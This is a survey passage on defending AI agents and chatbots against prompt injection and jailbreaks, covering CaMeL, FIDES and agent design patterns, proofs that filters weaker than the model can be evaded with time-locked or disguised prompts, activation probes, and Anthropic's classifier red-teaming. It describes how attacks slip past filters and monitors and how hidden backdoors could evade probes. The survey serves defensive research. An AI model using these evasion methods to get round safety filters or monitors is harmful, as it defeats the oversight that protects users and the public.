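The planner can also ask a quarantined model a restricted question. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner needs only a yes or no to decide what to do next. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer or alter the meeting's details, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. More generally, an answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, and a policy can accept short answers while refusing free text.

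### What the protection costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has attacks meant to make the agent do something else. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the type of attack the benchmark's leaderboard ranked most effective against that model. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

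| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stop the attacks even in a basic agent, but they also stop much of its work. Hiding data in variables recovers some of that work, because the planner's context stays trusted for longer. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same checks. Average success across the four settings still falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES.

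Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o, which often confused the variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES's success rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Current models are far more capable than either, so this part of the loss has probably shrunk.

A better model can't fix the remaining failures so easily. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues describe such failures as intended. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks are "data dependent", meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains. In the workspace setting only 5% are, so the policy may hamper an office assistant much less than an agent that pays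 bills.

The zeros in the table mean that no attack broke the policy, but false information could still get through. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which the researchers reclassified after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases such as actions that the policy permitted and attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did.

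The researchers also used the benchmark to assign the labels, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. That is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a developer who deploys an agent doesn't know the attacks in advance and has to work out which fields a stranger could write to. If the developer wrongly labels a field as trusted, the policy checks will let an attack in that field through, even though they are working as designed.

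### CaMeL when agents instruct other agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to two to four specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each model in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
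| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In every attack that got past CaMeL, data that the main agent treated as untrusted ended up in its instructions to a second agent, which mistook those instructions for its user's own words. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted data source will have some request for which hostile text can influence a planner.

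The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data in variables that the receiving planner can use by name but cannot read.

Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, nearly always against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no extra defence, so CaMeL could not improve its result on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests. For a strong model, the case for CaMeL therefore depends less on these scores than on the argument that hostile text cannot reach the planner. The scores are also hard to compare with those for FIDES because the models and agents differ, and Syed and colleagues caution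 against directly comparing defences that work at different layers.

The experiments used no data policies because any choice would have been arbitrary. The results therefore show the effect of the separation alone, without the labels that would catch a redirected report.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in performance more fully on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. The researchers conclude that more capable models lose less performance under the restrictions. They had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planner writes code to handle results it has never read. They consider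 this a small, one-time task for a developer.

### Narrower agents

Costa and colleagues tried to keep their agent as general as they could. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend deliberately limiting what agents can do. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

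| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the text arrives in those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
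| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | The values in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes along |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action the model chose while it still had the prompt |

The action-selector comes closest to avoiding run-time exposure, at least to third-party text, because no model reads that text. A customer service assistant could use it to fetch a link to someone's last order or direct them to the password settings. But the assistant can't use what it fetches to decide what to do next, so it can do little more than match requests in ordinary English to a fixed list of actions.

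Map-reduce keeps more of an agent's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could use an injection to get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but would gain nothing by it, because they could have sent a real invoice instead.

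Context-minimisation addresses the threat of a hostile user, which the other patterns mostly do not. In one example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers, and the system then removes the customer's words before the model writes the quote.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, which seem a poor fit for it because they normally look at the screen before every click. The planner writes a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. While the program runs, one quarantined model describes the screen and another answers yes-or-no questions about the description, such as whether there is a cookie banner. The interpreter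 uses the answers to pick a branch.

These plans are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The researchers report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of larger commercial models, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt on the same 109 tasks, the figure was 28%.

Foerster and colleagues also found that misleading content on a web page could steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, and the two cross-checks they tried did not reliably prevent it. Policies help less here than they do with email, because a rule can assess "send this file to this person", whereas "click at these coordinates" could mean almost anything.

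They reply that an attacker is still limited to steps the planner wrote for the user's task. Steering a plan to transfer money would also take several coordinated deceptions, while misdirecting a routine step like dismissing a banner takes only one. They add that the user or another safeguard can inspect a written plan before it runs, which is difficult with an agent that decides as it goes. The design may also improve privacy, since a company could run the reading model on its own machines and send the planner's provider only the user's request.

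Separating the models also takes more computation. In these tests, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. *ToolFence* (2026) evaluated several defences on AgentDojo and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only adjust the prompt or filter the input.

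### Who writes the labels and policies

A developer can write a CaMeL or FIDES policy without a collection of attacks, as long as they know which sources outsiders can write to and which actions could do damage. They can also test much of the mechanism with harmless text, for example by checking that the interpreter rejects an instruction containing a line from a web page. These designs therefore mostly avoid exposure to attacks at build time, unlike a classifier trained on sample injections.

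These designs require considerable work. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. People have to write and maintain its security policies, and frequent requests for approval wear users down. Willison welcomed the system but was nervous about anything that depends on ordinary users thinking through security policies, which he had found hard himself after two decades of working on application security.

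Microsoft has tried to move most of this work from users to developers. In May 2026 it added FIDES, an experimental feature, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a developer labels each data source once and the software tracks the labels from then on. If the developer forgets to label a tool, however, the software treats its output as trusted and public, which removes the protection. Microsoft is asking developers whether to reverse this default. That would be safer, but it would probably block more legitimate work until someone had labelled everything.

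GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line, also has experimental support for trust labels. The GitHub server that supplies it with data can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is convenient, but it assumes that private repositories contain only text from trusted people. If an employee pasted a customer's bug report into one, the server would label the customer's text as trusted.

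Other services need more preparation. Microsoft says someone has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes the labels on, and write or choose a policy. For tools whose makers have already described their effects, it suggests an easier starting point, which is to allow those that only read from a closed system and have a person review those that can destroy something. To reduce approval fatigue, it says the system should consult people only when it matters, such as when an action would show information to someone new, and tell them where the untrusted data came from. Fewer and clearer questions ought to help, since people tend to approve the current ones out of habit.

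Nikolaou and colleagues use software to catch policy violations earlier and to help write the rules. CaMeLoT checks the entire plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the checker can reject a plan that omits the approval and show the planner which path breaks the rule so it can try again. Because the checker simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

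CaMeLoT can also use a language model to turn the user's request into formal requirements, such as an action the plan must include. An ordinary program then rejects requirements that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. This saves labour, but a well-formed requirement can still misstate what the user wanted, and the checker would then enforce the mistake.

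## Mathematical limits on filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter for weapons instructions must judge what a text means and what someone could do with it, whereas a rule against emailing strangers works without anyone understanding the email. Filters also tend to be much smaller than the models they guard, so a text can be too difficult for the filter but easy for the model. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, no filter can always judge correctly. These theorems concern the worst case and don't show how often a real filter fails.

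### Why judging meaning can be impossible

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form, such as a ban on particular words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. A simple program can enforce a word ban perfectly. To show that rules about meaning are harder to enforce, the paper applies Rice's theorem to models that write code. This 1953 result shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Such a question is called undecidable.

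A program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever ends. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and no general method can do that for every program.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) extended the argument to any policy about a model's output. If the model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar result for programs that an agent proposes to run.

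Amer and colleagues' theorem does not cover real models, which stop at a maximum length. That limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so in principle an enormous table could list the correct verdict on each. Glukhov and colleagues made a similar concession about real computers, which have limited memory, but pointed to the difficulty of detecting malware as a sign that the problem remains hard in practice.

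Perfect control is sometimes possible if the check examines actions instead of text. According to Amer and colleagues, a monitor that observes every action a program takes, and can stop each one, can block exactly the harmful actions without predicting anything, as long as someone has listed the harmful ones. This doesn't help when the harmful act is giving a text to a person, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

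Disguised text creates a separate problem because it is as harmful as the original to a reader who can undo the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter can't consistently allow some outputs and forbid others if it checks only the output and has no information about which disguises the reader can undo, since any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise. This holds even for texts of limited length, but it assumes that the model can apply any disguise a user requests and that the filter must treat every possible disguise as real. The strict result also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt and answer together, as the exchange classifier does.

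Even a filter that understood every text perfectly could miss harm spread over several conversations. The separate functions in ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, can each have ordinary uses. A user could request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards, and a filter that sees only one conversation could not connect the requests. The user would need to know how the parts fit together, which limits how much a novice would gain. Glukhov and colleagues recommend established security methods, such as controlling access and monitoring users, instead of relying on better classifiers alone.

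### Filters with less time than the model

A filter must also answer quickly enough to be useful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with this constraint. In its setting, an untrusted model gives harmful answers to some prompts, and a filter reads each prompt first and decides whether to pass it on. The filter's developers can train it on data and try out prompts on the model, but the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal calculations. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything.

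The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that extra processors can't speed up. If the solution takes t steps, the assumption is that nobody can learn anything useful about it in fewer than roughly

t^ε

steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If t were a trillion and ε were one half, for instance, the puzzle would keep its secret for about a million steps. The 1996 puzzle depends on a conjecture that a certain calculation has no shortcut for anyone who lacks a secret. Later puzzles depend on other conjectures.

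Ball and colleagues studied an attack that locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and makes the result look like an ordinary prompt. The model would have time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, while the filter wouldn't even have time to detect that there is a puzzle. They proved that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The innocent prompts have to be varied so that the harmful ones can blend in.

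Two other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters, including some that run longer than the model. In both versions, the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key of its own. The main result also extends to filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them.

Their theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof relies on a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to, and that may take far longer to compute than either has time for. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the measure has to be separate because any program that could compute it would already be a filter. The theorem fits cases where harm appears only once someone acts on an answer. Ball and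 colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem seems less relevant to a weapons recipe that an expert could recognise on reading it.

### What follows for real filters

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the theorem more broadly than its proof allows. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state the limits precisely in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch. For every honest model, there is an altered version that a weaker filter can't protect. The altered version has a special mode that finds and solves the puzzle. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone can jailbreak a particular honestly trained model.

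Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider's filter has to work for any model it is given, so one bad model is enough to rule out a general guarantee. This matters most to a regulator or customer who can't inspect the model. A developer guarding its own model has more reason to believe that the model contains no such mode. However, Quanta Magazine reports that Fairoze and colleagues, in follow-up work, exploited the gap in computing power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots.

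*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) links many jailbreaks to the same gap, since filters must decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis while the model can reason at length. The link seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how common such failures are.

Amer and colleagues explain why an impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a low error rate. If a small set of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model produces, a filter could allow the harmless texts in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through and would wrongly block a harmless one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for any policy, although there may be no general way to build it.

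A low average error does not protect against attackers, because they choose their inputs. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of damage, the expected damage per use is at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is at least a dollar per use, however well the filter handles other uses. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to.

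In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes beyond the theorem, which compares the running times of a filter and a model. The theorem would apply even to a small, fast filter that was very expensive to train. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but that attackers might still fool such a filter with inputs designed for it.

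Ball and colleagues also use their results against Bengio and colleagues' proposal to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that people want AI systems to act as well as explain, so a trusted judge might not replace an untrusted agent. But running both would take a lot of compute, and a guardrail that used less would be the kind of filter the theorem covers.

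### Reusing the model's own reading

A filter with access to the model's internals can avoid some of this computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that separate guard models are the best option for people without such access, but that these guard models miss a rich source of information inside the guarded model.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For the token at position t, with activations x_t, it calculates

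p_t = σ(w · x_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, then adds up the results and a constant b. The sigmoid function σ (unrelated to the attack probability above) turns this sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful. A sum of −3 gives about 5%, 0 gives 50% and 3 gives about 95%. Developers set w and b by training the probe on labelled conversations.

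Running a probe on a model's activations takes very little extra computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

The training labels describe whole conversations, but the probe must give a score while the model is still writing. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, which the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Anthropic's researchers therefore focused training on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not get a whole answer flagged. Both changes helped, and the best probe used all the model's layers.

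On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, this probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch some attacks the other missed.

### Probes in Constitutional Classifiers++

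In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe takes over the initial screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, in which the system evaluated real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the one already in use.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
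|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and separate classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe system takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier alone. It refuses about 0.05% of requests, slightly more than the exchange classifier but far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers.

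Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk failure, and no attack got answers to all eight weapons-related questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because a system with the exchange classifier's failure rate would have had at most one failure in this many attempts about half the time. The results are better evidence that the large saving in compute didn't noticeably weaken the protection.

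Google DeepMind has also put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, some close to a million tokens. The probe had been trained only on short prompts, and averaging over a long one leaves a brief harmful passage with little effect on the score.

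A linear probe that used the highest running average missed only 1.7% of these attacks, but it also flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about security. A somewhat more complex probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, worked better. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Its overall accuracy was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe but consulting Flash on the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain appeared to beat either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

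When another model disguised harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A check that depends on the model it guards

The theorem about prompt filters does not cover probes, because the filters in it have no access to the model's internals. A model must work out what a hidden request is before it can obey it, and a probe might detect this in the activations, though nobody has shown that it always would. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis and warned that guarantees for them could be hard to establish.

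Access to a model's internals may not be enough if someone has built the model to deceive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a proof by Christiano and colleagues that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, an attacker can build a hidden behaviour into a model that no defence can reliably catch. Critics might object that ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) won't produce such a behaviour by accident ("SGD is not a cryptographer"). The paper suggests that safety training could have a similar effect, but it tests this hypothesis in only one narrow case study.

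It is also unclear how much a probe detects beyond a prompt's vocabulary. A probe might learn which words usually appear in harmful requests, as a simple text classifier could. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing probes with text-only classifiers on prompts whose words do not give away the answer. The low correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found suggests that their probe adds some information, but doesn't settle whether that information reflects understanding of the request.

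Using a probe moves the run-time exposure from a separate filter to the guarded model, which has to read the text anyway. Because a probe outputs only a number, it can also do less harm if it is fooled. But if the guarded model doesn't represent a text's meaning, the probe has nothing to detect.

The model must also process the suspect text before the probe can score it. This is acceptable for weapons questions, because the harm comes from the answer, which the system can stop while the model is writing it. With an agent, the hostile text may already have influenced the next action, so a probe would help only if the software waited for its score before running the tool call.

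Building a probe also involves exposure to harmful content, since its developers need labelled examples of harmful conversations. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a developer who changes the model has to check that the old probe still works and may have to train a new one.

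## Classifiers that must be taught what is dangerous

A classifier can block help with chemical weapons only if it has learned what such help looks like. Its developers need many samples of weapons advice, and samples of harmless chemistry that resemble it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had a language model write both. The system in that paper was the forerunner of the exchange classifier and the probes.

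### From a list of rules to a trained classifier

The developers begin with a "constitution", here a list of plain-English rules naming permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include common medicines and high-school chemistry, and the restricted ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list keeps the classifier from blocking too much.

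An ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful examples, so the developers use a helpful-only model, which has learned to answer every request and was never trained to refuse harmful ones.

| Stage | What happens | Hazardous material involved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | People list permitted and restricted topics | Names of topics, but no instructions |
| Examples | The helpful-only model writes questions on every topic, then harmful and harmless answers | The unguarded model and its answers |
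| Cleaning | Another model finds and removes accidental refusals | The same answers |
| Variation | Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples | Many more versions, some in the form of known jailbreaks |
| New attacks | The helpful-only model invents jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones | A collection of attacks |
| Training | Developers train classifiers on all of this, plus a large pool of harmless text | The finished classifiers |

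The cleaning stage matters because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag answers it should let through. Anthropic collected the harmless examples from outside contractors, not from its customers' conversations.

When the threat changes, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples. Anthropic did this in 2026 for the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which had been blocking too many harmless questions. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, redrew the boundary between permitted and restricted topics, made new training data and retrained the classifier.

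People in this process only need to write the names of dangerous topics. The helpful-only model writes the dangerous detail, which is then stored in the dataset. Someone who stole the dataset would have a sorted collection of weapons answers, and someone who stole the model could ask it for more. Anthropic can't just delete the model afterwards, because it needs a helpful-only model whenever it revises the rules.

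This may not add much to the company's burden. The released model has been trained to refuse, but it still contains most of the same knowledge, and Anthropic has to protect it from theft anyway. But the arrangement makes the classifier hard for outsiders to check. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions but left out some details of the method for security reasons. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also omits information that could help attackers.

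### Scoring an answer before it is finished

This first system has two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the software can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

Each training example has a single label y for the whole text, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. After each token t, the classifier estimates the probability p_t that the whole text will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

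λ × L_text + Σ L(y, p_t)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. L is small when the estimate is close to the label and large when it is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. Including it, with a weight of λ, helps to stop the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

The highest score so far is a better choice for p_t than the classifier's current score, s_t, because the software stops the answer once a score crosses the threshold and cannot reverse that decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The current score of 0.2 is below the threshold, but the user would never have received the third token because the score of 0.8 would already have stopped the answer.

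Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each text then teaches the classifier anything. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

They started with ω at 0, so that every token counted, and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Two systems, two sets of results

Anthropic tested a prototype against human attackers, then built a more usable version and ran automated tests on it. Some of the best-known results come from the prototype and others from the later version.

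| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 405 invited red-teamers, of whom about 183 took an active part | 5,681 attempts, using techniques left out of the training data |
| Main result | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 estimated hours | More than 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |
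| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic recruited them through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a method of getting answers to ten weapons-related questions, and paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimated the hours spent testing from usage logs and the testers' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, and "over 3,000" is the cautious end of the range.

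None of the 113 reports testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a helpful-only model would give. Nine contained more than six answers at that level. At the full level of detail, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all of their reports combined.

That is a good result, but it is much easier to achieve with a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic than with one people would tolerate. The later version is close to something a company could sell. Its 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. However, nobody had yet paid people to attack this version, and attackers who adapt usually do better than a fixed list of attacks.

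Sharma and colleagues tried to connect the two tests by applying the improved method to the prototype's original rules and running a sample of the testers' prompts through the resulting system. It let fewer attacks succeed than the prototype had, while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. But the testers had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, so the comparison probably overstates the newer system's advantage.

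One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

#### How much protection this gives

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct, detailed help with most of them. The paper makes the point with a simple model. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which is roughly what the best tester achieved, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of N steps is

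0.6^N

which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration and not an estimate. The independence is doubtful, since a method that works on one question often works on similar ones, and an attacker can also try again.

A more basic objection is that some attackers may need little help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a would-be attacker might be stuck at only one or a few points, so a single conversation could help a lot. For that person, the relevant figure is the chance of getting one good answer. The prototype's results varied widely by question. At half the full level of detail, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. Classifiers of this kind therefore seem to protect better against a novice who needs help throughout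 than against a trained chemist with one problem left to solve.

### Grading needs an answer key

Anthropic gave its testers questions that were not hazardous in themselves, but someone had to decide whether each answer contained real weapons information.

The researchers had helpful-only models answer every question without safeguards, then used those answers to generate a rubric listing the key information a good answer would contain. Another model scored each tester's answer against the rubric. An answer counted as a successful attack if it earned at least half the average score of the unguarded answers.

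A rubric of this kind is a condensed set of correct dangerous answers, and in one way it is more sensitive than the training data, because it leaves out everything that doesn't matter. After a first submission, testers also learned which of their answers had passed the halfway mark, and could then try once more. Sharma and colleagues point out that an ordinary attacker would get no such confirmation and would usually lack the expertise to judge an answer. The feedback makes the test stricter, but it also means that the organiser confirms to testers that some of their dangerous answers are good. Anthropic limited this by withholding the scores themselves.

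The rubrics were the weakest part of the test. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the marking, either with answers that earned points through length or with questions reworded to sound innocent. The researchers believe many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grader had trouble telling general knowledge from practical help.

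The same weakness explains why, on a sample of the testers' prompts in the paper, attacks succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training. Answering many of the reworded questions no longer required much harmful information. Training the model to refuse reduced the success rate to about 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction, though the exact percentages depend on a rubric that testers had learned to game.

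### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

A private company can't legally hold much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, so an AI laboratory can't work out by itself everything a classifier should flag. Anthropic instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

As the partners' first step, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The experts could compare the model's answers with classified information without telling Anthropic what that information was.

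After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they turned it into a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the result in August 2025.

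The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA then checked the verdicts, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier before repeating the process.

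| Who | What they held | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | A list of indicators, example prompts and judgements on the classifier's verdicts |
| Anthropic | The classifier and its users' conversations | Invented test prompts and the classifier's verdicts on them |

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These three figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If a share f of the prompts was concerning, then

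0.948 × f + 1 × (1 − f) = 0.962

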